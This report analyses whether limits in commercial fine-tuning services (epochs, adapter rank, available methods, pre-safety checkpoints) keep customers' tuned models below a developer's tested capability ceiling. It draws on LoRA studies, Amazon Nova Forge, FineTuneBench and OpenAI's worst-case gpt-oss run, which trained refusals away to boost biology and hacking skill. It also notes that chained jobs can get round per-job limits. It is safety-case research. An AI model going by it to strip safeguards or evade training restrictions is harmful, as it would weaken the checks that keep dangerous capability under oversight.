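Per-job limits add up when a customer runs several jobs in a row, each starting from the model tuned in the previous job. If a provider allows five epochs and 1 GB of data per job, three jobs allow 15 epochs on one file or five epochs on each of three files. Google requires the starting model to have been tuned on or after July 11, 2025, but its instructions give no maximum number of jobs in a row. OpenAI also lets customers start a job from a tuned model.

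Google's quota on tuning jobs limits how many can run at once, not the total number, and customers can ask for a higher quota.

Training in rounds has some disadvantages for the customer, who pays for each job. A model may lose some of what it learned in an early round when a later round covers different material, and each new job gives the provider another chance to check the data. But to enforce a firm limit on total training, a provider would have to add up the tokens or epochs across the chain of jobs that led to a model.

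### What an adapter's size means

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, called matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W as it was and adds a correction made from two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + s · BA

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank. Training adjusts only A and B, so the adapter for this matrix contains

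d·r + r·k = r(d + k)

trainable numbers, compared with d·k in the full matrix.

A rank of 1 makes the simplest possible correction: the adapter responds to one pattern in the matrix's input and adds one pattern to its output. Each further unit of rank adds another such pair. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, the sizes are:

| Rank | Trainable numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
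| 1 | 16,384 | 0.02% |
| 8 | 131,072 | 0.20% |
| 16 | 262,144 | 0.39% |
| 256 | 4,194,304 | 6.25% |
| Full matrix | 67,108,864 | 100% |

Google lets customers choose an "adapter size" of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Gemini 2.0 Flash models, and also 16 for the Gemini 2.5 Flash models. Its tuning guide doesn't define adapter size as rank, and explains only that the setting influences the number of trainable parameters and that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time. The permitted values are typical LoRA ranks, so adapter size probably means rank. If so, Google's upper limits for these two groups of models are ranks 8 and 16, shown in the second and third rows of the table of trainable parameters.

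The restriction may be less severe than it looks from the small percentages. What an adapter can store depends on how many numbers it contains, which grows with the model. If the matrix has twice as many rows and columns, an adapter of the same rank doubles in size, even though its share of the matrix halves. A real model also has hundreds of these matrices. Thinking Machines counted about 3 million trainable numbers in a rank 1 adapter across all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B. At rank 8 the total is over 20 million.

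Continuous tuning makes the limit on adapter size uncertain too. If the service resumes training the same adapter, the rank stays the same. If it merges the finished adapter into the model and starts a new one, the ranks can add up, so three rounds at rank 8 could produce a total change of rank 24. Google's instructions don't specify which method its service uses.

Providers have good commercial reasons to keep using adapters. A server can use one copy of the base model to serve many customers' adapters at once. Training also takes less compute. For a square matrix with N rows, Thinking Machines counts 3N² multiplications per token in full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr with an adapter of rank r, which is about two-thirds as many when r is small. Adapters are therefore likely to remain part of these services even if no one values them for safety. The cap on rank is less likely to last, because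 a higher rank costs providers little more.

### Adapters against full fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021 and reported that it matched or beat full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares the two methods on spotting unsafe prompts, cites their finding that on GPT-3, adapters with ranks of only 1 to 8 did at least as well as full fine-tuning while adjusting one ten-thousandth as many weights. If that held for every task, Google's limits would not reduce what its customers gain from fine-tuning.

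Biderman and colleagues, of Columbia University and the AI company Databricks, suspected that the early tests had been too easy, so they trained Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics in two ways. The first continued the model's original training on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, such as computer code and mathematical web pages. The second used questions with worked answers, totaling 73 million tokens for programming and 103 million for mathematics. They tried adapters with ranks of 16, 64 and 256, and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

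They measured programming skill on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems, and mathematical skill on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The best scores, in percent, were:

| Training data | Adapter, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, raw text | 22.4 | 26.3 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3 | 29.3 |
| Programming, worked answers | 49.8 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics, worked answers | 63.4 | 64.2 |

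When trained on raw text, even the largest adapter performed worse than full fine-tuning, and the gap grew with the amount of data. After 20 billion tokens of code, the adapter only roughly matched what full fine-tuning achieved after 4 billion. The largest adapter matched full fine-tuning or came close when trained on worked answers.

No service in the settings table advertises a rank of 256, however, and smaller adapters did much worse at programming. After four epochs on the worked answers, the score was 41.7% at rank 64 and 35.8% at rank 16. A customer limited to rank 16 would have scored about 14 percentage points below the best full fine-tuning run. This gap directly measures the loss in capability from a restriction, although longer training might have reduced it. In mathematics, rank 64 reached 62.4%, within two points of full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that smaller adapters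 suffice there because mathematics problems written in English are closer to the model's earlier training data.

To find out why adapters fell short, the researchers examined how full fine-tuning on raw code had changed the model. An adapter would have needed 10 to 100 times the usual rank to capture 90% of the variation in those changes. This fits the idea that a small adapter is too simple to hold everything the training taught, but it doesn't prove it. As the researchers point out, full fine-tuning may make a complicated change where a simple one would have worked just as well. They also didn't repeat the analysis for training on worked answers.

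Adapters did, however, do less damage to the model's other abilities, which usually get somewhat worse when it is trained on a new subject. After training on programming answers, the fully tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense, language and science, while a model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 50.9%. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found the same pattern when the two methods had learned the new task equally well, although adapters trained at very high learning rates could cause more forgetting. The restriction may therefore hinder a dangerous project that draws on several skills less than a test of one skill suggests. For example, a model that learns slightly less chemistry through an adapter but keeps its planning ability could be more useful than a fully tuned one.

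### Results since 2025

Thinking Machines judged adapters more favourably. Its researchers used newer open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and varied the adapter rank from 1 to 512. They trained each model for one epoch on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for step-by-step reasoning, and searched for the best learning rate for every combination.

At first, adapters of different ranks learned almost as fast as full fine-tuning. The smaller ones then fell behind, each at a point that depended on its rank. The researchers interpret this as the adapter running out of capacity. It keeps learning after that point but needs more training for each further improvement. On small and medium-sized data sets, adapters with spare capacity did as well as full fine-tuning.

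The result also depended on which parts of the model had adapters. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process that information and contain most of the weights. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the MLP layers, even with as many trainable numbers. A provider could therefore make fine-tuning noticeably less effective by leaving adapters off the MLP layers, without changing the rank. None of the settings in the table lets customers choose which layers get adapters.

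Thinking Machines has an interest in the answer because it wants to make fine-tuning widely available, but others can check its work. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and tools, publishes instructions for reproducing it in its own *LoRA Without Regret*. Baseten (2025), which sells computing services for AI models, found similar results when it used up to 30,000 examples to train a model to write clinical notes. Each example had about 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Adapters of rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind at the largest data size. If Google's adapter size is a rank, its limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been just high enough for this task.

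The two main studies' results on programming are hard to reconcile. Biderman and colleagues found that higher ranks did better from the first epoch, whereas Thinking Machines found almost no difference early in training. This may be partly because they measured different things. Thinking Machines mostly used log loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next token of a correct answer. Biderman and colleagues had the model write whole programs and ran them. One wrong token can make a program fail, so a small difference in log loss could mean a large difference in how many programs work. The studies also used different models, data and scaling factors, and nobody has run both measurements on the same adapters at ranks of 8 and 16.

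This disagreement matters for a safety case about hacking because programming is the most relevant skill. The penalty at Google's highest adapter rank could be anywhere from almost nothing to 14 points, so a developer shouldn't assume the larger figure.

Newer work gives little reason to expect LoRA to perform much worse than full fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites an average gap of 1.96 points between the two across more than 100 tasks, on a small older model. It also cites a 2022 review that gives reason for caution about earlier reports of equal performance. The review found that these reports often used the same data to select the best checkpoint and to report its score, and rarely tested whether the differences were statistically significant.

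A higher rank doesn't always help, either. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) reports that doubling the rank from 16 to 32 lowered average accuracy on common-sense questions from 81.8% to 80.3% in an experiment on a simplified form of fine-tuning with 15,000 examples. A maximum rank of 16 may therefore not be a restriction for a customer with a data set of that size.

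Researchers have also proposed many improved versions of LoRA, which a developer could use even if its service offers only the plain one. The advantage seems small. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared plain LoRA with several of these versions on mathematics and programming. No version was consistently best, and the largest difference across a wide range of ranks was 2.15 percentage points.

### How much data fills an adapter

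Thinking Machines offers a rough way to estimate when an adapter will run out of capacity. Earlier research on artificial data found that a network can store about 2 bits of information per trainable parameter. A model that already knows the language would need about 1 bit per token to memorise typical training text, so an adapter could memorise about two tokens for each of its parameters.

A rank 8 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, with roughly 22 million trainable parameters, would have room for about 44 million tokens, and a rank 16 adapter for about 88 million. Google's 1 GB file limit allows around 250 million tokens, so a customer who used all of it would exceed the capacity of either adapter on a model of this size. Google doesn't publish the sizes of its Gemini models, but at least some of them seem likely to have more than 8 billion parameters, which would give their adapters more capacity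 at the same rank.

Few specialist data sets are that large. A company with 5,000 technical reports of 4,000 tokens each has 20 million tokens, less than half of what the rank-8 adapter could memorise. The text of 100,000 scientific papers, at 10,000 tokens each, comes to a billion tokens, far more than the adapter could memorise or the file limit allows.

The estimate errs in both directions. A model can learn from its training data without memorising it word for word, so the requirement should be lower. But the 73 million tokens of programming answers in the 2024 experiment should just about have fitted into a rank-16 adapter, and that adapter still fell well short of full fine-tuning. A rank-64 adapter should have had ample room, but it still scored 8 points below full fine-tuning. The estimate is useful for distinguishing millions of tokens from billions, but a data set that fits may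 still produce worse results than full fine-tuning would.

### Why reinforcement learning needs little capacity

Reinforcement fine-tuning, where a grader scores the model's own attempts, provides much less information per token than supervised training. A worked answer of 2,000 tokens provides something to learn from at every token, while an attempt of the same length that receives a single pass or fail provides at most 1 bit. Thinking Machines estimates that the difference per token is about a thousandfold.

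In one of the company's experiments, a model worked on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. Those 320,000 attempts provided at most 320,000 bits of information, or 40 kilobytes. Even a rank-1 adapter, with 3 million trainable numbers, has far more capacity than this. As predicted, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the results. A larger test on harder problems gave similar results. The models also learned to check their work and abandon approaches that failed, whether the researchers trained an adapter or the full model.

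The argument also applies to much larger projects. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on about 5.3 million attempts. Counted in the same way, those attempts supplied about 5.3 million bits, which a small adapter could hold. Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could reproduce the result, but hasn't tested this.

The information from one attempt can't exceed the entropy of its score, a measure of how unpredictable the score is. A pass-or-fail score carries 1 bit if the model passes half the time, but only about 0.08 bits on average if it passes 1% of the time, and nothing if it never passes. A grader with 16 possible scores can supply at most 4 bits, which is very little compared with an answer of thousands of tokens. These figures apply to policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. Thinking Machines notes that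 other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more from each attempt.

A small amount of information can produce a large gain in capability. If a model can solve a problem carelessly or carefully but usually uses the careless method, very few bits are enough to make it switch, and its score may rise a great deal. The limit on adapter size therefore hardly restricts reinforcement fine-tuning, even though that method can produce some of the largest gains.

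The amount of exploration, meaning how many attempts the model makes, can limit reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI caps its setting for this, the "compute multiplier", at 10, but doesn't state how much computing power that represents. A low cap would hurt most on tasks where success is rare, because the model needs many attempts to find a few that work.

### Which gains the limits restrict

The settings restrict customers most when they want to teach a model a large body of new knowledge. This takes billions of tokens of raw text, which exceeds the limits on file and job sizes, and a small adapter would learn less from that text than the full model would. Continuous tuning lets the customer spread the data over several jobs, but unless each job adds new adapter capacity, later material has to share the same capacity as earlier material. The 2024 experiment supports premise 3 in this case,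 since an adapter at least 16 times larger than Google's published maximum still fell 4 points short in programming and 9 in mathematics.

These limits restrict training very little when the model already partly has the skill. Training on a few thousand good examples, or with a grader when the model sometimes succeeds, uses only a fraction of a small adapter's capacity. OpenAI's limit of 50 epochs is more than most such jobs need, and a learning-rate multiplier makes up for most of the lost control. A recent model trained on much of the scientific literature and a great deal of code has many such partly learned skills.

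Programming may lie between these two cases. A customer who wants the model to work with an unfamiliar programming language or a large private codebase is teaching it something new, and a limit of rank 8 or 16 may lower its score by several points. The loss is probably much smaller if the customer wants the model to spot a familiar type of software flaw more reliably.

A developer can measure the penalty directly, rather than infer it from other people's experiments, by training the same model on the same data twice, once through its own service and once with unrestricted settings. The comparison has to include full fine-tuning with a well-chosen learning rate. If the developer's evaluation run also used a small adapter with default settings, its result already includes much of the loss that the restrictions are supposed to impose on customers, and the margin between the evaluation result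 and what customers can achieve disappears.

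## Limits on the training method and the starting checkpoint

A limit on epochs or adapter size restricts how far customers can take a training method. A fine-tuning service also determines which methods they can use at all, and which version of the model they start from. A developer that holds the weights has options that most services leave out. It can:

- continue pretraining, the longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of books, web pages, code and other raw text;
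- update all the weights, where many customers get only an adapter;
- start from an earlier checkpoint, saved before the model had any safety training;
- write its own training objective, the formula by which training makes some outputs more likely than others;
- let the model use tools while it trains, such as a web browser or a command line, in an environment built for the task.

Premise 3 of the ceiling argument is that customers lose capability without these options. OpenAI has published a detailed account of a run that used some of them, which gives an idea of how much capability they add.

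### OpenAI's worst-case run

In August 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, an open-weight reasoning model. Testing only the released version would not have shown how dangerous further training could make it, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two sizes, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

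"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers an adversary who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but has technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. To find out what this adversary could achieve, OpenAI researchers continued gpt-oss's reinforcement learning on the system the company uses for its own reasoning models. The resulting models almost never refused requests, and their general abilities stayed largely intact.

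For biology, the team let the model browse the web during training, so that it learned to alternate between reasoning and reading. The training data included public and internal question sets in biology and chemistry. In early experiments the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team also built a data set to train that skill.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three in-house tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, it matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 (a Chinese open-weight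 model) with browsing. It did worse than the experts at debugging protocols.

For hacking, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or system to find hidden text. The model worked in a command-line terminal with security software installed. Its score on professional-level challenges, which the team had kept out of the training data, rose slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The team also tried supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions, and several ways of using more computing power at test time. None of these added more than four percentage points.

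Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains in biology to the model no longer refusing and being able to browse the web. Neither change helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused the hacking tests and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving up too soon on promising approaches. The model had already received a lot of general training as an agent, so the team was not surprised that a few hundred hacking exercises changed little.

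Much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology after fine-tuning came from its becoming willing to answer. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Browsing does add capability, but customers can connect a closed model to web search without training it.

The hacking result suggests a limit on how much a service's terms can matter. Write b for the model's untuned score. A customer can always leave the model untuned, so R, the best result through the service, is at least b. If the developer reports the higher of its scores before and after tuning, E is at least b too. It follows that

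restriction penalty = U − R ≤ U − b

R − E ≤ U − b

If the best unrestricted training adds only four points, the service's terms can't reduce customers' gains by more than four points, and customers can't exceed the developer's result by more than that. The ceiling would then hardly depend on the terms. But four points is what one team achieved, and the best possible gain may be larger. The researchers mention that their hacking data contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and that more elaborate scaffolding has helped in other studies.

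The model also dates from 2025, and agents have improved greatly since then. In Amazon's (2026) comparison of recent models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.5 scored 13.1% and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI's next generation, scored 58.3%. Gains of that size in general skill come from a developer's main training, and they are much larger than the gains the 2025 team got from specialised training in hacking.

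The study included one small experiment on a closed model, o4-mini. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology data sets in gpt-oss's pretraining, but not in o4-mini's. Wallace and colleagues trained both models not to refuse and then compared them, and gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict. They suggest that an adversary might not gain much quickly by pretraining gpt-oss on more biology text. This is weak evidence, since halving a data set is very different from removing it. They did not try continued pretraining, which they list among the ways someone might make the model more capable.

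OpenAI had a strong reason to look for the worst case with gpt-oss, because no terms of service would limit what others did with the model once it was public. The developer of a closed model has less reason to spend millions of dollars on such a run if it expects its service's terms to limit what customers can do. But the ceiling argument depends on the developer testing the model about as thoroughly as it would before releasing the weights.

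### Reinforcement fine-tuning as a service

Reinforcement learning, the main method in OpenAI's run, is now on sale from several providers. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* explains how the training works. The customer supplies prompts without answers, and a reward function that turns each response into a number. The service then repeats three steps:

1. The model writes responses to a set of prompts.
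2. The reward function scores the responses. It can be a piece of code, another language model acting as a grader, or a check of the customer's own design.
3. The service updates an adapter so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Suppose the model writes four responses to one prompt and they score 1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO, a common algorithm that AWS uses for its Nova models, compares each score with the group's average, here 0.25. The first response is 0.75 above the average, so the update makes it more likely. The others are 0.25 below, so they become less likely. If all four responses fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

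Google Cloud lists two models for this method, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash is not on the list, though customers can tune it by supervised training. Customers can have the model train with minimal thinking or with long reasoning before each answer. Prompts can contain text, images and audio, and 3.5 Flash also accepts video. A customer can start with supervised fine-tuning to teach the model the basics of a task and then continue with reinforcement, or run several rounds of reinforcement in a row. The trained model costs 1.5 times as much to use as the untuned one.

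Google's customers therefore have the same basic method as OpenAI's team and can supply their own reward. They can't change Google's training algorithm or update all the weights, though training adapters instead sacrifices little performance in reinforcement learning. The most important difference is probably that the loop Google describes scores the model's responses to a prompt, whereas gpt-oss could look things up or run programs before answering.

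Amazon gives customers more control over training. Its closed Nova models are available for reinforcement fine-tuning on SageMaker, AWS's platform for training and running models. According to AWS's *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) with Amazon Nova models*, customers can set how many responses the model writes per prompt, how random those responses are and how strongly training encourages exploration. They can also choose between training an adapter and fine-tuning the full model. The standard service supports only text and a single exchange between user and model, and each call to the reward function must finish within 15 minutes.

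AWS advises customers to measure the untuned model's reward before starting reinforcement fine-tuning. If the model already earns more than 95% of the possible reward, the training may be unnecessary, and if it earns none, supervised fine-tuning should come first. Reinforcement fine-tuning also works poorly when fewer than 5% of attempts succeed.

An optional feature helps customers who have many prompts of varying difficulty. The model predicts how often it would pass each prompt, and the service trains on those with predicted pass rates closest to 50%. A pass-or-fail attempt at a 50% pass rate carries more than three times as much information as one at 5%. By default, the service chooses from eight times as many prompts as it needs for training. Developers can do this selection themselves, but here customers get it by changing a setting.

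### Preference tuning

Google Cloud's preference tuning, like direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of responses and suits subjective preferences. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* explains that customers choose the number of epochs and the adapter size. AWS's *Nova Forge SDK*, a guide to its software for customising Nova models, lists DPO with adapters or full fine-tuning, but only for the older Nova 1.0 models.

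Customers would probably lose little capability if a service did not offer preference tuning. They could use it for more than matters of taste, for example by pairing a correct program with a faulty one, but each pair only indicates that one response is better than the other. If a customer already has correct answers, supervised fine-tuning teaches them more directly. If a program can check answers, reinforcement fine-tuning lets the model discover solutions that nobody has written down.

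### Training with customers' own tools

Many useful tasks take an agent dozens of steps. A model fixing a program may read several files, run tests, misread an error message and try again. If it trains only on single answers, it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

OpenAI developed Agent RFT, a version of reinforcement fine-tuning for such tasks. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, describes a beta version in which the model can call the customer's tools over the internet during training. After each complete attempt, the system sends the result to the customer's grader. In *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*, a presentation by OpenAI staff, Zi discusses how this training handles credit assignment, which means working out which of an agent's many steps led to the final score.

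Microsoft's closest equivalent may be its negotiated Frontier Tuning projects, which should make it possible to train a model on the systems the customer's staff actually use.

In OpenAI's own run, training gpt-oss with a real terminal mostly didn't correct the failures that held it back in the hacking tests, such as misjudging how long a command would take, though training with tools ought to correct such failures. The benefit may be greater when the tool is new to the model, such as a company's private software, because the developer's general training can't have covered it. The developer couldn't measure that gain in its own evaluation run unless it had the same software.

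### Amazon Nova Forge

AWS launched Nova Forge in December 2025. It gives customers more of the options a model developer has than Google's service does, but Amazon keeps control of the closed weights. A subscription costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025).

In *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, AWS argues that ordinary fine-tuning comes too late, because the model has finished training and is hard to steer towards a new field. AWS also warns customers that supervised fine-tuning won't teach a model new facts, jargon or recent events. That is probably too strong as a general rule, and AWS was selling Nova Forge as the alternative. But the warning is consistent with the experiments in which small adapters learned poorly from raw text, and it supports premise 3 for services that offer only late-stage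 tuning.

#### Earlier checkpoints

AWS trains Nova models in four stages. In the first, the model learns from trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate. AWS lowers the rate in the second stage, trains the model to handle longer texts in the third, and teaches it to follow instructions and behave safely in the fourth. Forge customers can start from a checkpoint of Nova 2 Lite taken after the second, third or fourth stage. With the older Nova 1.0 models, they can start as early as the end of the first stage.

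An early checkpoint is easier to change. New text introduced while the learning rate is still high can shape the model as much as Amazon's own text did. With a finished model, customers have to choose between teaching it little and damaging what it already knows. AWS recommends different kinds of training for different amounts of data:

| Customer's data | Minimum amount | Recommended training |
|---|---|---|
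| Raw text | 1 trillion tokens | Continued pretraining |
| Raw text | 100 billion tokens | Mid-training from an early checkpoint |
| Raw text or written-out reasoning | 1 billion tokens | Mid-training |
| Worked examples | 1,000 examples | Supervised fine-tuning |

Mid-training also uses raw text, but at a lower learning rate. A trillion tokens is about 8 million full-length books, so very few customers can have enough text for the first row. Some drug companies, publishers and governments probably have specialist collections of a billion tokens, enough for the third row.

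AWS tells customers to plan for supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning after continued pretraining, so that the model can use its new knowledge to complete tasks.

#### Mixing in Amazon's data

Forge customers can reduce forgetting by blending their data with the data that Amazon used to train Nova. They choose the overall share of Amazon's data and how much of it comes from each category, such as code, planning, mathematics or instruction following. In AWS's sample recipes, half of the data comes from the customer, and a small part of Amazon's half is examples of responsible behaviour.

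Data mixing matters for a safety case because it reduces forgetting, which otherwise limits how much a customer with only specialist data can gain from full fine-tuning. Developers avoid forgetting by mixing in their own general data. Forge lets customers do the same without owning such data, though AWS expects them to experiment with the proportions.

#### Rewards and environments

Forge customers can also run the environment in which the model practises. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* outlines how the work is divided:

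1. Amazon's training system asks the customer's software to start a set of attempts.
2. The customer's software manages the exchanges with the model, including any tools it uses, and keeps track of each attempt.
3. The customer's reward function scores the results.
4. The software sends the completed attempts back, and Amazon's system updates the weights.

This removes the standard service's single-exchange restriction and 15-minute limit. AWS's examples include chemistry tools that score molecular designs and robotics simulations that reward efficient work and penalise collisions. One customer, Nimbus Therapeutics, is building a drug-discovery assistant on Nova 2 Lite.

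Amazon controls the training algorithm, even though the customer controls almost everything the model encounters in training. Amazon may be loosening this restriction. AWS writes in *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs* that customers who want a custom algorithm can "write your own loop". But the offer also covers open-weight models, and it is unclear whether the option extends to the closed Nova models.

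#### Safety settings and serving

The earlier checkpoints have not been through Amazon's safety training, but a separate set of controls moderates a Nova model's responses by default. Customers with an approved business need can adjust these controls in four areas: safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025), some controls stay fixed for everyone, including those that protect children and privacy.

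AWS's documentation lists adjustable moderation settings only for Nova Lite 1.0 and Nova Pro 1.0, while reinforcement fine-tuning is available only for Nova 2 Lite. A customer who uses reinforcement fine-tuning, Forge's most powerful training method, therefore has to accept the standard moderation. This separation is useful for safety, but it may only reflect which features Amazon had finished for each model.

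Customers don't receive the trained weights. AWS promises that custom models stay in the customer's account, but according to *Amazon Nova customization on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod*, the checkpoints go into storage that the service manages and encrypts with its own keys. Customers then run the model on SageMaker or Bedrock. *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated classifiers that may check users' inputs and the model's outputs, without human review. If the classifiers detect a likely violation, AWS may ask the customer for an explanation and can suspend access. Like OpenAI's tests of tuned models, these checks look for harmful content and don't measure skill.

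Forge, the most permissive service for closed-weight models, was also meant to give subscribers early access to new Nova models. But Amazon's newest model, Ergo, released on December 1, 2026, has open weights, and customers can train it without Forge.

### Which differences affect capability

Google and Amazon leave customers with quite different sets of options:

| Developer's option | Google, Gemini | Amazon, Nova Forge |
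|---|---|---|
| Continue pretraining | None listed | Yes |
| Update all the weights | No | Yes |
| Start before safety training | None listed | Yes |
| Use its own reward | Yes | Yes |
| Train with its own tools | Not in the published loop | Yes |
| Choose the training algorithm | No | Unclear |
| Hold the weights | No | No |

Continued pretraining and full fine-tuning probably matter most for capability. Google's customers lack both, so the restrictions could substantially limit the gains for a publisher or a national laboratory with a very large collection of text that was not in the model's training data.

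Training with tools matters for long tasks in unfamiliar systems. A customer who can't train a model this way can still connect the same tools to a finished model, and a strong general agent may need little such training. The lack of tool training therefore limits weaker models most, and those are the models customers can most often tune.

The benefit of starting from an earlier checkpoint is easy to overrate. AWS advises customers who care only about their own tasks, and who have worked examples of them, to start from the finished model and leave out Amazon's data. A developer that starts earlier gives up the later training, including most of what makes the model follow instructions, and then has to rebuild it. The early checkpoint also lacks some safety training, which affects how often it refuses but adds no skill. A developer that wants to test ability without refusals can start from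 a finished model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The effect of controlling the algorithm is harder to assess. Customers can already express most goals through a reward function, so they lose only the choice of how the model learns from the scores. A better algorithm might help the model learn more from each attempt and save a lot of computing power. It is an open question whether the model would also reach a higher final score, given enough attempts.

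A customer who can already train all of a model's weights through a fine-tuning service would gain little capability from holding them. Holding them does let the customer run the model without moderation, monitoring or the risk of suspension. A safety case can rely on moderation, monitoring and suspension as control measures, but they don't keep a customer's model below the developer's measured score.

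Because of Forge, Amazon would also need a broader evaluation than OpenAI's to claim that its own result is a ceiling. The OpenAI team used reinforcement learning, its own data, a browser and a terminal. A Forge customer can use all of these with Nova 2 Lite and can also continue pretraining, which the OpenAI team did not attempt. Premise 1 still holds for Nova, because Amazon has the weights and can use every method it sells. But premise 2 fails if the evaluation run leaves out a method that customers can buy.

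## What customers have gained, and what their own data adds

The ceiling argument fails if a customer's tuned model can outperform the developer's evaluation run in a risky domain. The public evidence comes almost entirely from ordinary subjects such as news, medicine and programming. Some of it supports the argument, since customers who tried to teach models new facts through commercial services often got poor results. But customers have also raised models' scores on specialised tasks, and one scored about ten percentage points higher than the developer's published figure.

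### Teaching models new facts

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested how well the public services of the time could teach a model something it didn't know. They tuned three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two Google models (Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash). Two of their four data sets contained new knowledge and two contained changes to existing knowledge:

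| Data set | What the model had to learn | How the test altered the question |
|---|---|---|
| News | Facts from Associated Press articles of September 2024 | The same question in other words |
| Fictional people | Weight, height, age, job, favourite colour and home of 25 invented people | The same question in other words |
| Medical guidelines | Recent changes in clinical advice | A short patient case that depends on the change |
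| Code | Invented new names for parts of Scikit-Learn, a programming library | A line of code that needs the new name |

The training files contained questions with short answers, 150 of them about the fictional people and 50 on each of the other subjects. Training ran for up to 30 epochs on new knowledge and 20 on updates, with a batch size of 1 and the services' default learning rates and adapter sizes. The researchers then asked the altered questions, to see whether a model had learned the fact or only the wording. The best scores at any number of epochs, in percent, were:

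| Altered questions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 98 | 66 | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Fictional people | 89 | 35 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Medical guidelines | 54 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 22 |
| Code | 18 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Across all five models, accuracy averaged 37% on new knowledge and 19% on updated knowledge. The Gemini models lowered both averages substantially. The OpenAI models alone averaged about 60% and 25%.

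The OpenAI models had memorised the new facts almost perfectly, answering 91% to 100% of the original questions correctly, but they could rarely draw further conclusions from them. On questions such as whether an invented person weighed more than 150 pounds, no model gained more than GPT-4o mini, which rose from 38% to 45% after training. Four of the five models did worse after training when comparing two of the people. The models also applied facts where they didn't belong. One that had learned the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024 gave the same answer for a game in 2030.

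After fine-tuning through Google's service, the Gemini models reproduced at most 6% of the new facts in their training files, and extra epochs didn't help. When asked about the fictional people, they mostly replied that they didn't know of anyone with that name. Wu and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the earlier training behind such replies.

### Whether the restrictions caused the poor results

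FineTuneBench is not strong evidence for premise 3, that customers lose capability by training under restrictions, because OpenAI's terms can't explain all of the results. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o went through the same service with the same visible settings, yet one answered 89% of the reworded questions about fictional people and the other 19%. Adapter size is also an unlikely cause, since 150 short facts would fit into a very small adapter and the models had memorised them.

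The OpenAI models had memorised their training questions after 10 to 20 epochs, but their accuracy on altered questions kept rising up to epoch 30. A service with a low epoch limit, such as Amazon's limit of five for Nova, would have stopped training well before then and could have reduced the gain.

A clean test would be to train two copies of one open-weight model on the same facts, one under a commercial service's restrictions and one without them. If both copies did badly, the cause would be supervised fine-tuning itself. Nobody appears to have run this test on FineTuneBench's questions, or to have repeated the benchmark on the services of 2025 and 2026. However, several studies of unrestricted training are relevant.

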